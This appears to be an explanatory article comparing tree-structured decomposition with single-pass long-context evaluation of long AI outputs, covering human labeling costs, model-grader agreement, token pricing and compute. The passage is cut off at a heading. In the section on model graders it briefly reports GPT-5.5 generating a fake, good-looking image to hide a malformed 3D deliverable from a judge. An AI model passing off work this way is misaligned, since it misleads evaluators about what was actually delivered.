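# The cost of evaluating long AI outputs by recursive decomposition or in a single long-context pass

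## Two ways to evaluate something too long to check by hand

Evaluating an AI system's output means judging, for example, whether a summary is accurate, whether a program works, or whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) did what its user wanted. A person can read a short output and decide. Books, codebases and long agent records are too long for a person to read for every judgment, so developers have two main alternatives. They can split the evaluation into many smaller ones and combine the results, or they can give all the material to one model whose context window can hold it.

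The problem is most pressing in training. To train a model on a new task, developers need a training signal, which is information about which outputs are better. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) contrasts video games, which produce this signal automatically as a score, with summaries of novels, which a human has to judge. Training requires thousands of these judgments. Developers could instead count how many words of the summary relate to the topic, but a model trained on a measure like that may learn only to do well on the measure.

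Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or too specialized for people to judge unaided. One family of approaches splits the task into parts.

### One report, judged both ways

Suppose a model has written a one-page summary of a 300-page report, and someone wants to know how good the summary is. Language models process text in *tokens*, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. At 500 words a page, the report is about 200,000 tokens and the summary about 700.

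In a *single-pass evaluation*, one model call receives the report, the summary and some instructions, and returns a verdict, such as a score from 1 to 7 with a list of mistakes. This works only if the input and output together fit in the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input, which leaves 128,000 for output.

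The model has to process the whole input, a stage called *prefill*, before it can write the first token of its verdict. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) puts the wait for that token at about 10 seconds for a million tokens of input and 45 seconds for four million, on a model designed for long inputs.

A *tree-structured evaluation* of the same summary might cut the report into 30 chunks of ten pages. One call per chunk compares those ten pages with the summary and writes a short note: this claim is right, that figure is wrong, the summary leaves out this finding. These 30 calls are the *leaves*, the only nodes that work on the original text. Five more calls each merge six notes into one, and a last call, the *root*, turns the five merged notes into the verdict. *Height* counts levels above the leaves, so the leaves have height 0, the merging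 calls height 1 and the root height 2. That makes 36 calls where the single pass needed one, and the call that decides never had a page of the report in its input. (A person can take the place of the model at any node.)

Wu and colleagues describe a general procedure with two operations. Given a task, the model or person either responds to it or asks for the answer to a simpler subtask and then returns to the task with that answer. Each subtask goes through the same procedure, which makes the decomposition recursive. For text, a few lines of code can choose between the operations by checking whether the passage is short enough to respond to and, if it isn't, cutting it into pieces of similar length. For most other tasks, somebody has to work out how to split the task into subtasks, and Wu and colleagues leave open how many natural tasks can be split this way.

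The idea of the tree goes back to two proposals from 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to several copies of a model, the model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied the same recursion to evaluation under the name recursive reward modeling. In this method, a model that has learned an easier task helps the user judge the next model.

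Iterated amplification uses the tree to train the model, but the finished model doesn't have to follow it. Christiano and colleagues wanted this because solving the pieces independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". So a model that judges a long text in one pass looks much like the finished model they had in mind, although they meant to use the tree to train it.

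### Splitting the material, the question or the verdict

"Decomposition" covers at least three different operations, and their costs behave differently enough that it's worth keeping them apart.

The 30 chunks above are a split of the *material*. Splitting the *question* means replacing it with subquestions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred-page design document and someone who wants to know the largest risks of implementing the design. A person can break that question up without reading the whole document, and keep going until each subquestion turns on a few isolated facts. (The nonprofit Ought worked on this under the name factored cognition, which the course summary *AGISF Week 4* explains for beginners.)

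Splitting the *verdict* means judging separate criteria, or separate claims, and adding up the results. In Leike and colleagues' example of a fantasy novel, one helper summarizes the plot so that the user can judge it, while others check spelling and grammar, follow character development or assess the flow of the prose. The human labelers in the book experiment judged summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and, mainly higher up the tree, abstraction.

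Real schemes mix these. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to compare two designs for a public transit system that first splits the verdict into usefulness, cost and risks. Further down the tree, it breaks cost into questions such as what comparable projects cost to build and how this one differs from them.

If the report has *N* tokens, the summary has *s*, and the material is split into *m* chunks, the leaves process *N* + *ms* tokens, because each page goes to one leaf while the summary goes to all of them. In the example that is 200,000 + 30 × 700 = 221,000 tokens, about a tenth more than the single pass. The upper levels add only a little because they work on short notes. Splitting the verdict into *k* criteria, each judged with the full report in view, takes *k*(*N* + *s*) tokens, or just over 800,000 for four criteria.

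That last figure is an upper limit, since some criteria can be checked with far less than the full report. The labelers' guidelines had them judge coherence while ignoring the passage, so a coherence check on our summary needs only the summary's 700 tokens. Checking coverage requires going through the full report, because the summary could have left out any part of it. Accuracy is somewhere between the two, because a single claim may rest on a single page, provided that someone can find it.

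The same proviso applies to splitting the question, whose cost is the hardest to predict. Answering "Does the budget chapter support this figure?" requires reading ten pages, but answering "Does the report ever withdraw this recommendation?" requires reading all 300, and a handful of subquestions like the second will cost more than the single pass. Reusing work across subquestions can reduce the cost. Christiano and colleagues processed each context once and kept the result for all the subquestions about it, which sped up training about tenfold in their experiments on toy algorithmic problems. With prompt caching, a provider similarly stores the processed form of an input and charges less for later calls that use it.

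The kinds of splitting also leave different gaps. Chunks can cover every page and still miss a contradiction between page 12 and page 240, while a list of criteria may be incomplete. Leike and colleagues insist that the list must cover every aspect of the evaluation, because a model in training may drift in any direction on an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest having one model propose the list and another look for omissions.

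### Context windows from 2,048 tokens to a million

When OpenAI ran the book experiment, its GPT-3 models could not read a whole book in a single pass. Their context window held 2,048 tokens, about three pages, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* shows the window doubling with each model: 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018, 1,024 for GPT-2 in 2019, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022. Growth was much faster from mid-2023, when the longest windows began growing about thirtyfold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose data run to June 2025.

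The last column of the table shows the fewest pieces an evaluator could split the 200,000-token report into while leaving some room for the summary and the verdict.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) | Pieces | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | 100 or more | Rickard |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | 3 | Epoch AI |
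| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | 1 | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 1 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 1 | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | 1 | Subquadratic |

Recursive decomposition stopped being necessary for a document of this size in 2024. Flagship models have since settled on context windows of about a million tokens, well short of the record. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for all four of its current models, including the cheapest, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reports the same for Alibaba's newest model.

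Million-token context windows have recently become more common. Claude Sonnet 4 first got one in 2025, and the developer Simon Willison noted on March 13, 2026 that Anthropic had made the window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes a customer whose agent reviews code. Large changes did not fit into 200,000 tokens, so the agent had to work in chunks and lost track of dependencies between files. With the larger window, it takes in the whole change at once, and the customer reports better reviews. Code review is a form of evaluation, so this is an example of switching from decomposition to a single pass. However, the evidence is a testimonial in a seller's announcement, which gives no figures for the improvement.

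A model with a large context window can lose accuracy long before the window is full. Epoch AI also used two long-context benchmarks to estimate how long an input can get before a model's accuracy falls below 80%. The estimate was about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, and roughly 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a one-million-token window.

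Some material still doesn't fit. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of an agent's computer use recorded as screenshots, and ten million hold about six hours. An eight-hour working day recorded this way would overflow every window in the table, so an evaluator would have to split or shorten it.

### What to compare, and on which task

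Where both methods are possible, choosing between them means weighing human labor, money, waiting time and errors. Human labor is the time people spend reading, judging and designing the split. The bill depends on the number of model calls and the tokens they process. Waiting time is separate from the bill because the 30 leaves can run at the same time, while the root has to wait for the merges. Errors can arise in decomposition when a wrong note from a leaf is passed up to the root, and in a single pass when a very long input makes the call less accurate.

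Much of the evidence on these costs comes from experiments in which a model produces something, usually a summary or an answer. Fewer experiments test a model as a judge. Writing a summary of the 300-page report is a different task from judging one, but both tasks appear in the same experiments because decomposition uses the same parts for both. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that a person who judges a book summary directly has to read the book, but can work faster from the model's summaries of its parts. The model also uses those partial summaries to write its summary of the whole book. The quality of the final summary shows how well the model writes summaries, while the time a labeler takes to choose between two summaries shows how long evaluation takes.

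During training, labelers judged each summary only against its direct input, which above the leaves of the tree meant other summaries. A summary near the root could therefore get a high rating for being faithful to the summaries below it, even if those were wrong about the book. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 books in full and then rated summaries of the whole book. These ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate subtasks.

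How well results about producing an answer apply to evaluating one depends on the task. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks, but not for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no. To judge whether "yes" is the right answer to a question about 200,000 tokens of text, a model more or less has to answer the question itself. Tests of long-document question answering are therefore a fair guide to how well a model would judge such answers.

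Summarization is a worse guide to how well a method evaluates. A good summary can leave out nine tenths of a report's findings, but a judge that skips even one page may miss the evidence that the summary is false. A recursive tree whose notes lose small details might therefore write decent summaries and still be unreliable at checking them.

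## Human labor: what decomposition was built to save

When OpenAI trained a model to summarize books, labelers' time was scarce. They needed over 12 hours on average to read a book, and training used about 100,000 labels. Wu and colleagues used recursive decomposition so that people could provide those labels without having read the book, and they recorded how long each kind of label took.

### The tree and the training loop

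A fixed program cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, which left room in the 2,048-token context window for other material. An average book had about 200 of these passages, which were the leaves of the tree. Each node at height 1 summarized 10 to 13 leaf summaries of at most 128 tokens each, so a book had about 20 such nodes. Higher nodes combined up to eight summaries, and the root was usually at height 3. One model wrote the summaries at every height.

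A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so each call also received summaries of what came before. A call on pages 5 and 6, for example, received the text of those pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4, with the oldest dropped if they did not all fit. The team also tried passing along the preceding text, but results got worse because the context window was too small for that text to be useful.

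People first wrote summaries, called *demonstrations*, which the model learned to imitate. The model then wrote two summaries of the same input, and a labeler picked the better one. These choices, called *comparisons*, trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which summary a labeler would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the summarizer wrote many more summaries and the reward model scored them. Training pushed the summarizer toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The team repeated this cycle many times.

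To label a node above the leaves, a person needs the summaries below it. The best existing model wrote those summaries, because having people write them "would be prohibitively expensive". Training began with the first leaves of each book, then moved to the *first subtree* (one height-1 node and the leaves under it), and reached the full tree only when the lower summaries looked reasonable.

### Thirteen hours against fifteen minutes

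After the 12 hours of reading, a labeler needed over an hour to summarize the whole book. For a leaf task, the team estimated 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Labelers usually read each passage once and made three comparisons, and the measured time was 1.8 minutes per comparison. Across all heights, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

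| One label | Labor | Labels per 13 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of a whole book, including reading it | 13 hours | 1 |
| Summary at a typical node | 10 to 15 minutes | 52 to 78 |
| Summary of a leaf | 6.5 minutes | 120 |
| Comparison at a leaf, with shared reading | 1.8 minutes | about 430 |

Wu and colleagues put the difference at "over 50x", which matches the slow end of the second row. They estimate that the hours it took to produce 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

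The ratio is calculated correctly, but it compares different products, since a leaf label covers only about half a percent of a book. If people had written every summary in the tree, the 200 leaves alone would have taken nearly 22 hours, and the height-1 nodes another 3 to 5. That is about twice the time it takes to read and summarize the book. The saving therefore came from labeling a few nodes per tree, letting a model fill in the others, and relying on the trained model to do well on nodes that nobody had labeled, rather than from splitting the work itself.

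The team estimates that a comparison carries less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands, but the number of bits is a poor guide to a label's value. On leaf tasks, once the model had learned from 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, further comparisons improved it far more efficiently than further demonstrations did. A whole-book label adds a different kind of information, whether the summary got the book right, which no leaf label can provide.

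The ratio also holds only if each reading of a book yields one label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using one reading for several labels could save a lot of time, but they found it hard to get several distinct summaries of a book out of one contractor. It is easier to get several ratings from one reader. In the final test, people who had read Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* rated at least 15 summaries of it by the larger models. Spread over 15 ratings, 12 hours of reading comes to 48 minutes per rating, before the time spent judging. That is about four times the 10 to 15 minutes of a typical node task, so most of the fiftyfold advantage disappears for someone who has many summaries of one book to evaluate. Reusing a reading helps less in training, where 15 ratings on one book can't replace ratings on 15 different books.

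Nobody trained the whole-book alternative, so the "over 50x" figure compares costs, not results. Wu and colleagues thought training it with naive methods would probably have been infeasible, since the model would have to learn which parts of an extremely long text a good summary depends on.

### What the labels bought

The final test used 40 of the most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two people read each book, and they agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of model summaries. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

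The labelers reported that the model often confused characters and credited actions to the wrong people. It also tended to list events without explaining their overall significance. One summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency. Nonfiction summaries were generally rated higher than summaries of novels, and all six nonfiction books were among the 11 highest-rated.

Some mistakes began at the leaves. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The request is for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter, which the leaf did not contain. The model wrote that the character was asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next level up, who saw only the leaf summaries, would have had to mark down a summary that mentioned a dance.

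Wu and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of their setup. They add a harder case, in which a book builds up love or resentment through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a major theme.

According to the team, scores drop from single nodes to whole books because errors at every level accumulate in the final summary. They would have liked labelers to consult the original text when the summaries below a node were confusing or contradictory. The models couldn't do this because their context window was too short, and allowing it would also have complicated the software and made the labelers' job harder.

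Labels from the upper levels turned out to be poor value. A model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as one trained on full trees, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had several possible explanations:

- They had done little tuning of the largest models, because of the computing cost.
- The input summaries got worse toward the root, and labelers agreed less with one another when the inputs were less coherent.
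- Only about a third of the reinforcement-learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up most of the tree.

Most of this does not explain why more full-tree data made the large model worse, and the team could not rule out a bug or chance. A small part of the tree was enough, which limited the human labor needed. But extra human judgment near the root, where the model forms the summary of the whole book, did not produce a better summary in this experiment.

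### What people charged to judge book summaries

By 2023, general-purpose models could summarize books without special training. Researchers who only wanted to evaluate these models no longer needed 100,000 labels, but they still needed people who could judge the summaries, and they looked for ways to avoid paying people to read the books.

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged only coherence, which means whether a summary makes sense on its own. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, without reading the books, and marked every confusing passage. Each summary took about half an hour and cost $15, so two summaries of each book took 100 hours and cost $3,000 in total. Reading the books first, at 12 hours each, would have added 1,200 hours. But without reading them, the annotators could not tell whether a summary was faithful to its book. Chang and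 colleagues did not evaluate faithfulness because of the length of the books.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of errors, one sentence at a time. Human reviewers accepted 78.2% of the errors GPT-4 flagged and 79.7% of those flagged by human annotators. This comparison tests for false alarms, not missed errors. They estimate that the model grader saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work. The experiments it made possible cost $10,000 in model calls, so the hours are the clearer gain.

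Someone has to know a book to judge whether a summary is faithful to it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. GPT-4 broke each summary into separate claims, and the annotators checked every claim against the text. Checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. Checking all 3,158 claims across 26 books cost $5,200.

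So the checking took nearly as long as the OpenAI labelers needed to read a book, even though these annotators already knew the story. When the checking is this detailed, using annotators who have already read the book saves only about half of the labor.

At the time, using a model instead of human annotators saved little money. Kim and colleagues paid about $1,070 to have Claude 3 Opus check 723 claims, giving it an entire book with each claim. This came to $1.48 per claim, compared with about $1.65 for their human annotators. The model was also unreliable at detecting unfaithful claims, with an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 58.2 out of 100.

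*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) limited its human checks to summaries of one book, because paying several annotators to read books or legal documents would have been prohibitively expensive. It also notes that the published cost of FABLES does not include the cost of reading the books.

### Model graders for long outputs

A summary is short even when the book is long, but models now also write long reports and produce whole sets of files, which can take an expert many hours to judge. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare the results of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each task had nine comparisons, so every model tested required about 2,000 expert hours. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which covers investment research, an annotator took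 tens of hours to grade a single report.

Model graders cost very little compared with human graders. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, grading 2,304 reports cost $629 in model calls, or 27 cents each. Ten PhD-level annotators checked just 12 reports, which required judging 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion.

The quality of automated verdicts is harder to judge, since experts often disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed among themselves 71% of the time. They do not consider the grader a full substitute and still recommend human experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the model agreed with an individual expert on pairs of research reports 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. But this rests on 50 judgments of ten pairs,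 and the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 54% to 80%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports low agreement, 68%, among the three experts who scored each of its 200 Chinese research reports.

How often a model grader agrees with people depends heavily on the model. On reports by OpenAI's research agent, *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that GPT-5 matched the human ranking of report pairs 75% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 30%. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), graders judged whether a report met each criterion on a list. With yes-or-no answers, their agreement with people was between 0.72 and 0.76 on a scale to 1, at least 0.12 below the best agreement between people. Allowing "partly" as an answer lowered the graders' agreement with people by about 0.20.

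The Center for AI Safety has also tried to replace its human judges, because its benchmark of digital work was becoming more expensive to score. It built an agent that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. But the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* discusses this grader under the heading "Human Judges Remain Necessary". In one example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The 3D model it delivered with the picture was malformed, so a judge who looked only at the picture would have been fooled.

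Research reports are easier to grade than book summaries in one respect, because a judge can assess much of their quality without reading a second, longer text. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could detect false or invented content in a summary when given it with up to about 100,000 tokens of the novel. At the longest length, with a plain instruction, the commercial models averaged 67% to 83% accuracy across sound and faulty summaries, weighting the two kinds equally, where guessing would give 50%. Two human annotators reached an agreement of 0.902, but their task was easier because they saw a sound summary and a faulty one side by side.

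### The saving that remains when nobody reads the leaves

If models do the work at every node, tree-structured and single-pass evaluations both need almost no human labor per verdict. The fiftyfold saving came from comparing a person who reads the book with a person who doesn't, so it gives neither method an advantage when a model does all the reading.

People still have to check whether the grader can be trusted, and small pieces remain useful for that. To get reliable summaries of 29 Chinese novels, the *LongNovel* team had annotators write and revise them in units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses small pieces, but for evaluation. It ties each question about a novel to one 4,000-token chunk, lets models answer from the full book, and then grades the answers against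 that chunk alone. Three graduate students supplied the correct labels for 600 cases of each kind.

GPT-4o, grading by chunk, matched the graduate students' labels 91.6% of the time on whether the source supported a sentence in an answer. The majority vote of three crowd workers matched them only 67.8% of the time, so the model was better than the cheap human labor it would replace. An existing method that gave GPT-4o the full text matched them 52.9% of the time. This strongly favors decomposition, but the chunk-based grader had a large advantage because each question came from a known chunk, so nobody had to search the book for the evidence. An evaluator given an arbitrary summary would have to do that first.

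The labor saved in checking also depends on keeping the leaves small. At the OpenAI labelers' pace of 2.5 minutes per 600 tokens, a person needs about 17 minutes for a 4,000-token chunk and about seven hours for one of 100,000 tokens. Larger context windows have encouraged larger leaves. For FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo summarized the books in chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus in chunks of 180,000. The average book had 121,000 tokens, so checking one of those leaves by hand is little different from reading the book.

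For some claims, the size of the leaves makes no difference. The FABLES annotators had trouble finding evidence for statements about a novel's themes or style, even when they knew at once whether the statement was true. One explained that an accurate citation "would be the whole book". A person checking a grader's verdict on such a claim needs to have read the book, whether the verdict came from recursive decomposition or a single pass.

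## Model calls, tokens and the bill

When a model does the work at every node, an evaluation costs roughly what its model calls cost. Providers charge by the token, and more for output than for input. Comparing the cost of a tree with that of a single pass therefore mostly means counting the input and output tokens each one uses.

### Counting calls and tokens

Suppose a tree has *L* leaves and every higher node merges *b* notes (*b* is the tree's *fan-out*). The level above the leaves has *L*/*b* nodes, the next has *L*/*b*², and so on up to the root. The number of calls is the sum of the levels:

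*C* = *L* + *L*/*b* + *L*/*b*² + … + 1 = (*bL* − 1)/(*b* − 1)

For the 300-page report with 30 leaves and a fan-out of six, the formula gives 35.8 calls, which rounds to the 36 counted earlier. A fan-out of two needs almost two calls per leaf, while a fan-out of ten needs about 1.1, so nearly all the calls in a wide tree are for leaves.

Each node writes one note, which its parent reads. If the text has *N* tokens and each note has *o*, a tree of *C* nodes writes *oC* tokens and reads *N* + *o*(*C* − 1). The second term uses *C* − 1 because no node reads the root's output.

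Output usually costs several times as much as input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same two prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that ratio, each token in an intermediate note costs as much as six tokens of the original text, five for writing it and one for reading it. If every level shortens its input by a factor of *c*, the notes add up to *N*/*c* + *N*/*c*² + … = *N*/(*c* − 1) tokens. Compared with a single pass, the tree then costs about

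1 + 6/(*c* − 1)

times as much. The number of calls has dropped out of the formula, and what matters is how short the notes are. Notes a fifth as long as their input make the tree 2.5 times as expensive as the single pass. For a tenth, the figure is 1.7, and for a fortieth it is 1.15.

### One book in 224 calls, in seven and in one

The tree in OpenAI's book experiment was near the expensive end. Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each level, and capped summaries at 128 tokens for leaves, 192 at height 1 and 384 above that. The table shows their tree for a 120,000-token book, assuming every summary reaches its cap.

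| Level | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | 200 | 120,000 | 25,600 |
| Height 1 | 20 | 25,600 | 3,840 |
| Height 2 | 3 | 3,840 | 1,152 |
| Root | 1 | 1,152 | 384 |
| Whole tree | 224 | 150,592 | 30,976 |
| Single pass | 1 | 120,000 | 384 |

At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the tree costs $2.44, about 2.5 times as much as the single pass at $0.98. Output makes up a sixth of the tree's tokens and half of its bill. The real summaries seldom reached their caps, so these figures are a little high.

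A tree costs much less when the model has a larger context window. Suppose six calls each read a 20,000-token chunk of the same book and a seventh merges their notes, with every call writing 500 tokens. The seven calls read 123,000 tokens and write 3,500, for $1.12. A single pass that also writes 500 tokens costs $0.98, so the tree is only about 15% more expensive. Most of the extra cost of the 2021 tree came from its small chunks, which were necessary because of the 2,048-token window.

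The actual tree cost more than the table shows, because each call also included as many earlier summaries as would fit. With full-length summaries, the window would have filled up after about ten leaves. After that, each leaf call would have used 1,920 input tokens to summarize 600. The whole tree would have used about 418,000 input tokens, and at today's price ratio it would cost 4.7 times as much as the single pass.

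These calls all produce summaries. A call that evaluates a summary must also include that summary and the criteria for judging it. If these add 1,000 tokens per call, the 224-call tree uses 224,000 more input tokens, and its cost rises from 2.5 to 4.3 times that of the single pass. The seven-call tree's cost rises from 1.15 to 1.19 times. Small leaves therefore raise the cost of evaluating a text more than the cost of summarizing it.

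Reasoning adds to the cost in the same way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) notes that this model does not accept requests with reasoning switched off. If each call in the 2021 tree wrote 500 tokens of reasoning, the tree would cost seven times as much as a single pass that also wrote 500. A fair comparison would let the single pass reason for longer, because it covers the whole book. But it would have to write almost 150,000 tokens of reasoning to cost as much as the tree, and GPT-6.2 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one answer.

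### The computing work behind a token

The price of a token is only loosely related to the computation needed to process it. For each token, a model uses each of its *P* parameters in one multiplication and one addition, or 2*P* operations in total. It also performs *attention*: in each layer, it compares the token with every earlier one and takes a weighted sum over them. This takes about 4*w* operations per earlier token, where *w* is the width of the layer. In a text of *N* tokens, a token has on average *N*/2 tokens before it, so attention adds about 2 × layers × *w* × *N* operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses this estimate.

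GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The first term is therefore 350 billion operations per token. The second grows by about 2.4 million operations for every token of text and catches up with the first at roughly 148,000 tokens. A model of this shape with a large enough window would need the following amounts of work for the 120,000-token book:

| Method | Tokens processed | Work, in units of 350 billion operations |
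| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 120,384 | 218,000 |
| 224-call tree | 181,568 | 183,000 |
| Seven-call tree | 126,500 | 144,000 |

Ranking the methods by number of operations almost reverses their ranking by price. The 224-call tree costs 2.5 times as much as the single pass at current prices but needs about a sixth fewer operations, because each of its calls attends to at most a couple of thousand tokens. The single pass needs more operations than this tree once the text exceeds about 76,000 tokens. The gap widens with length because the tree's operations grow in proportion to the text, while the single pass's attention operations grow with the square of the text's length.

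That calculation assumes *dense* attention, in which every token attends to all earlier ones. In *sparse* attention, each token attends to only some of them. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that itself uses a tree. It groups every 16 consecutive tokens under a node that summarizes them, then groups the nodes the same way until the top level has at most 4,096. For each new token, the model scores the top nodes for relevance, opens the 256 with the highest scores, and continues downward until it reaches actual tokens. For the nodes it leaves unopened, it uses only their summaries.

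At a million tokens, each new token attends to 1.16% as many entries as it would with dense attention. With GPT-3's dimensions, this would add roughly 16% to the computation per token, whereas dense attention would multiply it by almost eight. The single pass would then need less computation than the 224-call tree at any length up to a million tokens, and about as much as the seven-call tree.

The speedup on real hardware is smaller than the operation counts suggest. Wang and colleagues measured a 3.2-fold speedup in prefill at 524,000 tokens, using a small model of four billion parameters on one graphics processor. At a million tokens, their model scored 60.5 out of 100 on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. The best alternative they tested scored 40.0, but 60.5 is still too low for a model used as a judge.

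In the book experiment, Wu and colleagues considered training one model to summarize a whole book directly, and expected this to save little computation at test time because their leaves already accounted for most of it. The leaves do process 80% of the tokens in the table of the 224 calls, and a single model with dense attention would have needed more operations than the tree in that table. But if earlier summaries filled the window at most leaves of the real tree, much of the leaves' work was rereading those summaries, which a single model would not have to do. A single pass would then have needed less than half the real tree's operations, even with dense attention.

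### Trees of questions

A tree that splits the material stops growing when it runs out of text, but one that splits the question has no such limit. If every question leads to *b* subquestions, there are *b*^*d* questions at depth *d*. With five subquestions per question, a tree of depth four has 625 questions at the bottom and 781 in total. One more level brings the total to 3,906.

A person, a model or a program also has to choose the subquestions. In Wu and colleagues' general procedure, the person or model working on a node decides after each answer whether to ask for another subtask or to respond, so later subtasks can depend on earlier answers. If a model makes each decision in a separate call, a tree of *n* nodes takes *n* calls to answer and 2*n* − 1 to decide, so the 781 questions take 2,342 calls. The book experiment avoided the decision calls by using a fixed program to do the splitting.

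In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a model that can call itself on subtasks can solve any computable problem with an exponentially smaller context than it would need in one sequence. The theorem limits the size of each call but not the number of calls. The construction behind it may need exponentially many nested calls, and it can solve the same subtask repeatedly unless the system stores answers for reuse. Yang and colleagues add that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read. If a fact is hidden in a long document, some call still has to find it.

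Rereading makes question trees expensive. If each of the 625 bottom questions requires the full 200,000-token report, together they use 125 million input tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2, that costs $1,000, compared with $1.60 for reading the report once.

Prompt caching greatly reduces this cost. The first call stores the processed report at 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes, or at twice the price for an hour. When later calls read the stored text, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price on most of its models, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2, or 20 cents per million tokens. With caching, reading the report 625 times costs about $27. If every question in the tree gets a 500-token answer, writing the answers and passing them up the tree adds about $19. The total is about $46, which is far below $1,000 but still 28 times the cost of a single pass with an answer of the same length.

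This discount is new. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists cache reads at $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 in June 2026 and 25 cents for Fable 5.1 in September. At the June price, the 625 readings would have cost about $127. Woolf puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of coding agents' token spending, since these agents resend their whole history at every step. Price cuts aimed at such agents have also lowered the cost of any method that repeatedly rereads the same text.

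At a fortieth of the price, the entire 300-page report costs as much from the cache as seven and a half pages cost fresh. A question that needs ten pages is cheaper to answer with the whole report in view than with the ten pages alone, provided the report is already in the cache. When many questions concern the same text, then, cutting it into pieces no longer saves money on input. (Whether a model answers better from ten pages than from 300 is another matter.)

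In evaluation, the effect of caching is clearest when a judge checks many claims against one book. FABLES reported a cost of $1.48 per claim for such checks in 2024. Reading an average book from that study costs 2.4 cents with Fable 5.2's cache. Caching saves nothing when a tree splits the material, because each page goes to only one leaf.

Providers also charge for storing the cache. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours, and 40 cents per million to read it. Google charges by the hour, at $4.50 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Keeping the 200,000-token report in Google's cache for an hour costs 90 cents, more than twice the cost of reading it once without a cache. Caching saves money if hundreds of questions arrive within the hour, but not if only two do.

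### Distillation and debate

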